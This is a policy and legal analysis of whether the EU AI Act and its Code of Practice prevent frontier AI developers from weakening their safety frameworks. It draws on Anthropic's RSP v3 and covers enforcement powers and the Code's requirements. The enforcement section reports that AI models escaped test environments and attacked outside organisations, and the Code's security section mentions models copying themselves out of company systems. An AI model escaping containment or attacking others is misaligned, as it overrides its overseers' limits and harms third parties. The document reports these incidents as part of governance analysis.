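Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and would not follow it. A company that prefers a race to a joint slowdown has no reason to agree to slow down. That is a serious problem for a voluntary pact but a much smaller one for a law, which binds the company whether or not it agrees. Karnofsky himself accepts that safety can't be left to the companies.

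He also says that the main reason for version 3.0 was to correct design flaws Anthropic had discovered by using the policy, not to respond to competition. He has an interest in this explanation, but he supports it with detail, some of which shows reputation affecting what the company did. He believes Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for chemical and biological weapons than it would have without the policy, because it had publicly set itself that goal. Staff in many departments then had to cooperate on work that some of them would not have put first.

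Many people understood the next set of goals to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Anthropic dropped the obligation. The insider standard may be a smaller example. Campos suspected that Anthropic narrowed it because the company was not ready to meet it. Karnofsky recalls that some people took the standard to require protection against even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he says would have been unrealistic in the time available.

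Premise 1 is therefore roughly right but too sweeping. Concern for its reputation was enough to keep Anthropic to a difficult goal that it could reach, but not to a promise that might have required it to stop. A legal duty would matter most in the second case, where it would also be hardest to obey.

### A joint promise without a law

If no company wants to be careful alone, the companies could make a joint commitment. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept independent audits and have a board-level committee review reports on their internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026).

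President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In the model, the companies have all said they will choose "keep", but a company that loosens its safety framework still gains as much as before, minus any embarrassment. Audits could increase that embarrassment by making a breach easier to see, but they would not add a fine.

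The agreement has one advantage over the Code in that Meta signed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

Supporters of the EU rules expect companies to respond differently to law. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that companies tend to complain about rules first and comply later. They say Google at first claimed it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They also predict that American judges will treat a failure to follow the Code as evidence of negligence, which would add a second penalty to the EU's fines. Their examples show that companies can meet a rule they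 had called unworkable, but those rules required something fairly definite, such as deleting a search result or cutting emissions.

### Four strengths of rule

A penalty deters a company from loosening its framework only if the rule forbids the change. "The law prevents weakening" could refer to any of four rules:

- A strict ratchet allows a company to make its framework stricter but never looser.
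- A fixed floor sets one minimum for every company. Papadatos gives an example from aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours.
- A rising floor is a minimum that goes up as the state of the art improves.
- A duty to record and explain permits any change, provided the company documents it and gives its reasons.

Suppose a developer's framework is at 8 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and the legal floor is at 5. Under the third rule, the floor will rise to 7 in two years. These numbers are also invented.

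| Rule | Drop from 8 to 6 | Drop from 8 to 4 | Rise from 8 to 9, then return to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ratchet | Forbidden | Forbidden | Return forbidden |
| Fixed floor at 5 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Floor rising from 5 to 7 | Allowed now, but the developer must reach 7 within two years | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Duty to record and explain | Allowed with reasons | Allowed with reasons | Allowed with reasons |

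The drop from 8 to 6 is a weakening, and only the strict ratchet forbids it outright. A floor of 5 leaves the first payoff table unchanged for any company above it. Each company can still gain by loosening its framework until competition has brought both down to 5, where the floor stops them from going lower.

How much weakening the EU rules prevent depends on how much they require. Caroli and Uuk say that the rules reflect what many companies already do. If so, many kinds of weakening would break them. If the rules require much less than current practice, the leading developers could weaken their frameworks considerably and still comply.

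None of these supporters asks for a strict ratchet. Campos describes a rising floor, in which he expects the AI Office to revise its view of the state of the art from time to time. The Code combines a rising floor with the fourth rule, since signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and record how and why they change them.

A legal minimum that rises with the state of the art has its own weakness, because someone has to decide what the state of the art is. If the AI Office looks mainly to the leading companies' practices, and those companies all loosen them together, the minimum may stop rising or even fall. Campos hopes outside researchers will help set the standard. He thinks that if they develop a better method and bring it to the AI Office, the Office could be asking companies to use it within 8 to 12 months.

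Yet even Campos expects the Code to improve the best practice more than the worst. He thinks the least careful companies will do as little as they can get away with, and that the EU alone will struggle to stop them. New safety methods remain available to others once they exist. This is a good reason to value the Code, but it doesn't show that the Code holds everyone above a minimum.

### The case against a strict ratchet

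Only a strict ratchet would rule out every kind of weakening, but supporters don't demand one. Karnofsky's essay explains why they might hesitate, though it is about a voluntary policy.

A ratchet would lock in mistakes. Karnofsky worries that by concentrating on the theft of model weights, Anthropic may have neglected duller security work that would protect against many more threats. It put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but the company later learned more about its priorities. Under a strict ratchet, it could have added the other work but could not have relaxed the earlier requirement to free up staff for it. He also expects people who find a rule unreasonable to comply with its wording but ignore its purpose.

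The ratchet would also penalize early ambition. In the example above, the developer at 8 could never go below 8, while a rival that never promised more than 5 could stay there. The law would place a heavier burden on the more careful company and so weaken its competitive position.

Companies would anticipate this and promise less. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version of Anthropic's policy if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonourable. If disapproval alone can have that effect, the prospect of a fine would presumably have a greater one.

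Finally, rigid consequences can distort a company's judgement of its own models. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Williams and Freund see the same perverse incentive in the old policy.

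### How supporters can reply

Supporters can answer the objection about locked-in mistakes by saying that a good rule specifies the result and leaves the method open. Campos praises the Code for doing this. Its recitals also recognise companies that achieve equal or better safety by other, more efficient means. A company could then drop a measure that had proved useless without lowering its level of protection. This reply is weaker when the required result is itself the mistake, as Karnofsky suspects of the emphasis on theft of model weights.

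A common floor largely answers the complaint about early ambition. It sets the same minimum for the careful company and its rival, and the careful one can lower its commitment from 8 if it has promised too much. It also prevents companies from responding to the law by promising less than 5. Above 5, they still have a reason to keep enforceable commitments modest, and there is some evidence that they do.

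To counter biased self-assessment, Papadatos proposes that independent evaluators test the models as well. Outside testing would make it harder for a company to overlook a dangerous capability. It can't completely remove the pressure toward bias while the company writes the thresholds, because the company can set them at levels it doesn't expect tests to show its models have reached.

Karnofsky and his critics are closer on the duty to explain. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that it is bad or harmless, which requires knowing what changed and why. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disliked the loss of firm commitments but thought it more honest to abandon them openly than to alter the policy quietly just before a release. A legal duty to record and explain changes would make quiet ones riskier, but a company could still go from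 8 to 4 as long as it gave its reasons.

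## How far the framework duty is legally binding and who enforces it

No article of the AI Act requires providers to have a safety framework, so premise 2 of the supporters' argument, that EU law obliges them to have one, holds only for companies that sign the Code. A company that breaks its framework therefore breaks the law only if it also breaches one of the Act's own duties.

### What Article 55 requires in writing

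Article 55(1) sets out four duties, in points (a) to (d). Point (a) requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. This produces a record of the tests on one model, but a provider could keep excellent records without deciding which results would make it hold a model back.

Point (b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, comes closest to requiring a framework. It covers risks from developing, selling and using a model, and a large company could hardly manage all of these without a settled procedure. But point (b) does not oblige the company to write the procedure down, set thresholds in advance or stick to them. Recital 114 of the Act mentions "risk-management policies" as one example of how to comply, but recitals only help courts interpret EU law and create no duties of their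 own.

Point (c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This duty begins only after something has gone wrong. Point (d) requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider that narrows its written security standard breaches point (d) only if its remaining protection is inadequate.

The Act does require one substantial document, the technical documentation described in its Annex XI. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists this separately from the four duties. For a model with systemic risk, it includes the provider's evaluation strategies and results, and its adversarial testing. Unlike a framework, which commits a company to what it will do with its next model, this documentation describes what the company has already done with an existing one.

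Because the Act regulates conduct, a provider can't escape a duty by deleting a passage from its framework. If a model poses a systemic risk of manipulating people, the provider must assess and mitigate that risk whether or not its framework mentions it. For the same reason, the Commission can't object to a framework only because its text has become looser. It has to show that the provider's actual evaluations, mitigations or security don't meet the Act's requirements.

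### What signing the Code proves

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they meet these duties. They may rely on a code of practice until Europe's standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a technical specification written at the Commission's request. They may follow that standard once it exists. Or they may demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

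Under the text of Article 55(2), only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties that the standard covers. This presumption means that the Commission must assume the provider complies unless it has evidence to the contrary.

Under the first of the Code's specific objectives, in the version published by Zacherl, "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Many descriptions of the Code mistakenly suggest otherwise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will assume that a company adhering to the Code complies with the Act, and calls this "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign.

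The difference would matter most for a framework that includes every element the Code lists but does little to limit risk. A signatory might, for example, set its systemic risk tiers so high that none of its models will ever reach them. If signing gave a presumption of conformity, the AI Office would have to rebut it before acting. Because signing gives no such presumption, the Office can accept that the company followed the Code's structure and still find that it has not mitigated its risks. The law is stricter with signatories in this respect than CSET's account implies.

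CSET is right that signing the Code has practical benefits. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so they do not have to devise and defend their own method of complying. But this promise is enforcement policy, and the Commission could change it without amending the Act.

### Signatories that break or leave the Code

Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, withheld or falsified information, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested. A signatory that ignores its own framework does not necessarily do any of these things.

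A provider that broke a commitment in the Code could no longer point to the Code as evidence that it complied with the AI Act, at least on that commitment, and the AI Office would have an obvious reason to investigate. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take account of a provider's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. Presumably a provider that kept its commitments could ask for leniency and expect more of it than one that broke them.

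A signatory can also leave the Code. All of its duties under Article 55 would continue, but it would no longer have to keep a Code framework. It would instead have to satisfy the Commission by other means, such as the gap analysis mentioned earlier. A developer could therefore lawfully drop its framework altogether by withdrawing, though it would face closer scrutiny and probably some bad publicity. The large Western developers that signed the Code evidently prefer to stay, since they were all still on the Commission's list in September 2026.

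Companies that never signed the Code, such as Meta, are in the same legal position as one that has left it. They face the same duties and the same maximum fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, expects the difference to be in how the AI Office treats them. Christoph argues that if the Office visibly questions non-signatories more closely, as the Commission has warned it will, other companies will have a reason to sign. If it doesn't, staying outside the Code will have very few disadvantages.

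### Article 56 and the Code's own future

Article 56, as adopted in 2024, let the Commission give the contents of a code more legal force in two ways. It could approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding decision that needs the member states' backing. Approval would give the code "general validity" within the EU. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could also set common rules for all providers itself.

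The Commission had no reason to write common rules, because it endorsed the Code in the summer of 2025. General validity might also have less legal effect than the phrase suggests. The Act does not define the term, and EU data protection law uses it for industry codes of conduct that companies are free to join or ignore. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, still described the Code as voluntary when enforcement began in August 2026.

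The Code can also become weaker. The AI Office has committed to reviewing it every two years, and the first review should come by about mid-2027. That commitment doesn't limit the reviews to making the Code stricter. If a new edition dropped a requirement, signatories could remove the corresponding passage from their frameworks and still comply with the Code. They could also decline to sign a stricter edition.

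Article 55 limits how far the Code could be loosened, because providers can rely on a code only if it covers the Act's duties. But those duties are broad enough that two quite different codes could both plausibly cover them. A harmonised standard could also be looser or stricter than the Code, and its strictness would matter more because companies that followed it would get a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not offer.

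### The Commission's powers over a weak framework

By law, the Commission holds the powers over providers and exercises them through the AI Office. Christoph describes these powers as a sequence that starts with questions and can end with removing a model from the market. Each power has a limitation when the problem is a weak framework.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Limitation when a framework is weak |
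|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Exposes the weakness but does not correct it |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes | Tests the model, not the policy |
| Article 93 | Request risk mitigation, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Requests for mitigation depend on an evaluation that raises serious concern |
| Article 101 | Impose fines | The Commission must establish a breach of the Act, not just of the Code |

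#### Information and access

A provider that receives a formal request for information under Article 91 must answer truthfully. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing such a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation. So if the AI Office formally asks a company how it applies its framework, and the company describes safeguards it has quietly abandoned, the Commission can fine it for the answer without first proving that the safeguards were necessary. It is harder for the Commission to act against a company whose framework requires little but is described honestly.

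The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations under Article 92. Under this regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't track what the evaluators do. When the Commission considers whether an outside expert is independent, it must look at the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

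Before August 2026 the EU had to rely on persuasion. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The Commission can now set a deadline and fine a provider that misses it.

#### Corrective measures

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, gives a power to make providers comply with their obligations under Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55. Articles 53 and 54 deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Most summaries, including Christoph's, describe this power more broadly.

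For the risks that frameworks address, the Commission has to use the next part of the provision, which lets it request mitigation measures if its evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU as a whole. Where necessary and appropriate, it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission therefore has no express power to tell a company to rewrite a framework because it is too weak. It would have to evaluate one of the company's models, find a serious risk and request measures against that risk. Or it could open proceedings for a breach of Article 55, and the company might rewrite its framework to improve its position. Both routes affect the framework only indirectly, through a dangerous model or inadequate conduct, and a company can loosen a rule in its framework long before it has a model to which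 the rule applies.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

#### Fines

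Fines are capped at 3 percent of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He notes that the 3 percent cap is lower than those in the EU's data protection law (4 percent) and its Digital Services Act for online platforms (6 percent). But the Commission imposes the fines on AI providers itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement of data protection law by 27 sets of national authorities.

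Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can also see the documents the findings are based on. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous, from the day it stops. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a normal limit of ten. A provider therefore can't simply wait for the deadline to pass, but a fine may come several model generations after the decision that led to it.

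### Binding commitments under Article 93(3)

One paragraph of Article 93 comes closer than anything else in the Act to stopping developers from weakening their safety commitments. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during this dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

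Suppose a provider has narrowed its protection against theft by insiders. The AI Office considers the remaining protection inadequate and opens a dialogue, in which the provider offers to restore the earlier standard. Until the Commission adopts a decision making that offer binding, the provider could still return to the narrower standard by editing its framework. After the decision, it can add protection but can't remove what it promised.

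This is still not a strict ratchet as defined earlier, because Article 93(3) locks in only what the decision contains, not every improvement a company makes. A company that later went further than it had promised could retreat to the promised level. The decision therefore sets a fixed minimum for one company, which that company proposed.

The company has an incentive to propose weak commitments, because it needs to offer only enough to persuade the Commission to close the case, and its rivals won't be bound by what it offers. The mechanism also covers only commitments to implement mitigation measures against systemic risks at EU level. A promise to pause training until safeguards are ready could probably qualify, but a promise to publish regular risk reports or explain changes to a framework seems less likely to.

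Christoph compares the mechanism with EU competition law, in which companies under investigation often offer commitments to avoid a formal finding against them. Competition law has a clear penalty for breaking these commitments. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer Windows users a choice of web browser, as it had promised.

Under the AI Act, it is less clear whether the European Commission can fine a provider for breaking its commitments. The Commission can reopen the proceedings under its implementing regulation. But Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a company could argue that the Commission never requested a commitment the company itself had offered. The implementing regulation refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", which suggests that the Commission would reject this argument. Until a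 court has considered the point, a cautious regulator would also gather enough evidence to prove the underlying breach.

Christoph thinks the first dialogues will show how serious the AI Office is. Substantive commitments would show that the regime can produce results without years of litigation. Providers would take vague assurances as a sign that the Office wants to avoid a confrontation. The wording of any commitment would matter, because a company that promised only to "maintain appropriate safeguards" would be almost as free to weaken its framework as before.

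### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Commission's powers took effect. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but, as Wilson Sonsini confirm, did not postpone enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's official text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and nothing in Article 93 is marked.

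The Omnibus left the AI Office's powers over safety frameworks intact but gave the staff who use them more other work. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes a clearer supervisory role and wider enforcement powers. According to the European Commission, the Office now also supervises AI systems from the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. While the law was still being negotiated, Christoph warned that these additional responsibilities would strain an already understaffed office.

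### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission started with security incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

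The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

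The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents became public in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. On security, the Office asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

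In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which it might open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening formal proceedings would be a further step, which the Commission takes to prepare a decision to impose a fine. Some headlines overstated how far the process had gone. For example, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies.

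No published account links these actions to a company's decision to revise its safety framework. The actions do concern topics that frameworks cover, and the additional questions on Article 55 that providers of models with systemic risk received in August may well have dealt with frameworks. But the known cases began with a break-in. They show that the AI Office will pursue a company whose safeguards have visibly failed, though not whether it would pursue a company only for weakening its commitments.

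Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned against this pattern before the first requests went out, telling Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should deal with the full range of risks, including those to fundamental rights. She was mainly concerned that cyberattacks and loss of control would crowd out other subjects. A regulator that chose its cases based on press coverage would probably also overlook most revisions of a safety framework.

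The AI Office has created channels through which it could learn of less visible changes. People who work with a provider can report possible violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, so an employee could alert the Office if a company stopped carrying out one of its tests. Companies that build on a provider's model have a separate channel. The Office also receives signatories' complete frameworks, so it can compare successive versions itself.

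### The research exemption

The two cases have exposed a disagreement about how far the Act applies inside a company. The Act covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to them. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times considered it unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in, for the same reason.

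The Commission also has arguments in its favor. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The wording of Article 55(1)(b) supports this view because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. It would be odd to include development if everything before release were exempt.

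How the company uses the model may also matter. Under the Act's Recital 97, a model generally counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal uses, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model in its own operations may therefore already be covered. Testing a model in a closed environment is harder to describe as putting a system into service.

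One way to reconcile the provisions is that the duties begin when a model reaches the market, but the provider must then also be able to account for the risks of developing it. On this reading, the Act would more easily cover a test on a model that the company has already released, or later releases, than a test on one it never releases. Only the EU's courts can settle the question.

The scope of the exemption matters for safety frameworks because some of their most demanding promises apply before release. Examples include Anthropic's former commitment to pause training and Google DeepMind's decision to extend safety reviews to large internal deployments. If the exemption is broad, the Act would not stop a company from withdrawing such promises, as long as it kept the model in question off the market. The Code might still include stricter commitments, but the Commission would struggle to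 fine a signatory for conduct that the Act excludes.

### Staff and political pressure

Critics doubt that the AI Office has the capacity to use its powers. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, Uuk reports. Voss belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The New York Times found that limited staff and money had hampered the Office's work. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

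Recruitment is difficult because the Office competes for staff with the companies it supervises. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, plus a tax advantage, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. To compensate, the Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and can hire specialist firms to test models. This outside expertise helps more with evaluating models than with overseeing frameworks, which requires officials to follow each company's documents over several years and understand what a changed definition allows.

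The Office also faces pressure from Washington. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American commercial interests. Most developers whose frameworks are at issue are American.

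The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how it might enforce the framework duty. It opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and then against other large platforms, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph believes the cases still changed companies' behaviour, because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission asking detailed questions. The team that handled those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

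## What minimum content the rules fix and what they leave to the provider

The supporters' Premise 3 is that the law fixes what a framework must contain. For signatories, that content comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The chapter fixes which dangers a framework must cover, which decisions it must explain and how carefully the company must test its models, but not how dangerous a model may become before the company has to strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model.

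### Fixed and open content

The chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has ten commitments divided into more detailed measures, along with a glossary and four appendices. Most requirements combine a fixed element with one the provider fills in.

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four specified systemic risks are always included | Whether any other risk is systemic |
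| Tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached | Where each tier lies |
| Acceptance | A written and justified method, with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable and how wide the margin is |
| Going ahead | No further development, release or use while the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Safeguards | They must hold up against people trying to defeat them | Which safeguards each tier requires |
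| Security | Protection against insiders and capable non-state attackers | Whether to expect attacks by states as well |
| Testing | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Which evaluators and which tests |

#### Risks and tiers

A signatory can't argue that one of the four specified risks is irrelevant to its model. For each, it has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and define tiers. For any other systemic risk it identifies, the signatory may use different acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit it.

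At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

The final text of the Code lets a signatory express its estimate of a risk as a single word, such as "moderate", although *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes the Code as requiring quantitative risk indicators. Risk tiers must be measurable, but the glossary does not define "measurable". A tier could be a test score, or a description of an ability that testers judge a model to have or lack.

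#### The rule against going ahead

Measure 4.2 is the closest thing in the Code to a promise to pause. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead, and it may have to withhold or recall the model.

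The rule applies to every signatory, with no exception for one whose rivals are less careful. But each signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. The glossary defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" as the criteria a signatory uses for this decision, and does not define "acceptable".

#### Security and outside testing

The security requirements are much more exact. Every signatory must aim to protect its models from non-state attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. RAND uses almost the same terms to describe the attackers that level 3 of its security scale should stop.

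Signatories must also protect against insiders, which the glossary defines to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The security goal covers state-backed attackers only if the company expects them, given what its models can do.

An appendix lists specific measures, such as encrypting model weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them and running background checks on staff who could obtain them. A company may replace any of these with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

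Both the company's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators must not depend on the company financially or be under its management. The company can do without them if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one (defined below), or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

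The Code sets several numbers for security, testing and reporting. Besides the €1 million attack, it requires at least five random samples from each relevant test in the Model Report, and treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. None of these numbers limits how dangerous a model may be, so the Code has no equivalent of the aviation standard that Papadatos mentions.

### How the drafters settled the list of risks

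One of the main disputes during the drafting was over which risks should be mandatory. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), participants disagreed about whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers to society or should give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. The third draft, which prompted the letter from the Act's negotiators, treated some risks to fundamental rights as optional.

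The final text partly accommodated them. When a signatory compiles its list of possible systemic risks, it must draw on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic processes. It then analyses the list and decides which risks are systemic and stem from its model. The signatory must therefore consider such risks, but it can conclude that none of them qualifies.

That conclusion will often be easy to reach, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can discriminate too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls the result a compromise and notes that the four specified risks barely touch on fundamental rights, except under harmful manipulation.

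Meta still thought the Code demanded too much and didn't sign. For the companies that did, the compromise determines which risks they can later drop from their Code frameworks. They can't drop cyber offence, but they can stop covering discrimination if a new analysis finds that the risk is not systemic.

### Two frameworks for biological risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much the open elements matter. Suppose that two signatories measure biological risk in the same way, but one has written a strict framework and the other a lax one. Both ask volunteers with no laboratory training to attempt a set of harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon. Of the volunteers who can use only the internet, 10 percent finish all the tasks. The companies then repeat the test with volunteers who also have help from the model.

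| Required element | Strict framework | Lax framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | 30 percent of volunteers finish; 60 percent finish | 90 percent finish |
| Safety margin | Each tier counts as reached 10 points early | The tier counts as reached 5 points early |
| Safeguards at the first tier | Filters on prompts and answers, plus identity checks for sensitive work | Training the model to refuse, plus usage rules |
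| When the risk is acceptable | Below the first tier, or if outside testers can't defeat the safeguards | Below the tier, or once the safeguards are in place |
| Forecast for the first tier | Within a year | Not for at least five years |
| Security goal | Insiders, non-state attackers and states | Insiders and non-state attackers |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Yes |

In each company's test of a new model, 40 percent of the volunteers finish the tasks. The strict framework sets the first tier at 20 percent, so the company has to install its filters and identity checks and have outsiders test them before release. The lax framework sets that tier at 85 percent, so the company finds the risk acceptable and releases the model without any safeguards against biological misuse, even though the model made untrained people four times as likely to succeed.

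The lax framework addresses each item the Code requires. It covers the specified risk and sets a measurable, capability-based risk tier that the model has not yet reached. The company applied a safety margin, used outside evaluators and went ahead only after finding the risk acceptable. Only the Code's more general standards could rule this framework out.

#### Is the lax tier "appropriate"?

Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" tiers, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The chapter's recitals say signatories should interpret every measure in light of that purpose. A tier that does not account for a fourfold increase in success does not seem suitable for managing biological risk, so the AI Office would have a good argument against it.

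The company could reply that harmless tasks are a poor guide to real weapons, because a person who finishes them would still need materials, equipment and luck. It might therefore regard 90 percent as the first result that shows a serious danger. The Office could cite the precautionary principle, which the recitals call particularly important where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment. The Office would probably win a dispute over a tier set at 90 percent.

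The Office would find it harder to object to a company that set its tier at 50 percent and its margin at 5 points. That tier would count as reached at 45 percent, so the company could release the same model without safeguards. The Office would have to show that 50 percent is unsuitable, even though the Code gives no number and experts might reasonably disagree.

#### Is the lax framework state of the art?

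Commitment 1 requires the whole framework to be state of the art, so the Office could compare the lax framework with those of other leading companies. If most of those companies required safeguards once a model gave significant help to novices, a company that waited for a 90 percent success rate would fall well short of the state of the art.

Such comparisons are difficult when the other frameworks describe their thresholds in words, because nobody can say exactly what percentage corresponds to "significant help". It is also uncertain whether the state of the art includes the choice of a threshold, since research can show that one way of testing a model is more accurate than another but not how much danger society should accept. The glossary's definition of the state of the art includes governance as well as research and technology, which gives the Office some basis for arguing that it covers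 thresholds too.

#### Can the company justify it?

The duty to give reasons probably puts the most pressure on a lax company. Its framework must explain how its tiers ensure the risk is acceptable. Its Model Report must give a detailed justification for going ahead and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The company also can't rely on the tier alone. Measure 4.1 requires it to consider everything it learned from its risk analysis, including its estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risk, with comparisons to human performance where they apply. The AI Office would therefore read that volunteers did four times better with the model, along with the company's explanation of why this didn't matter.

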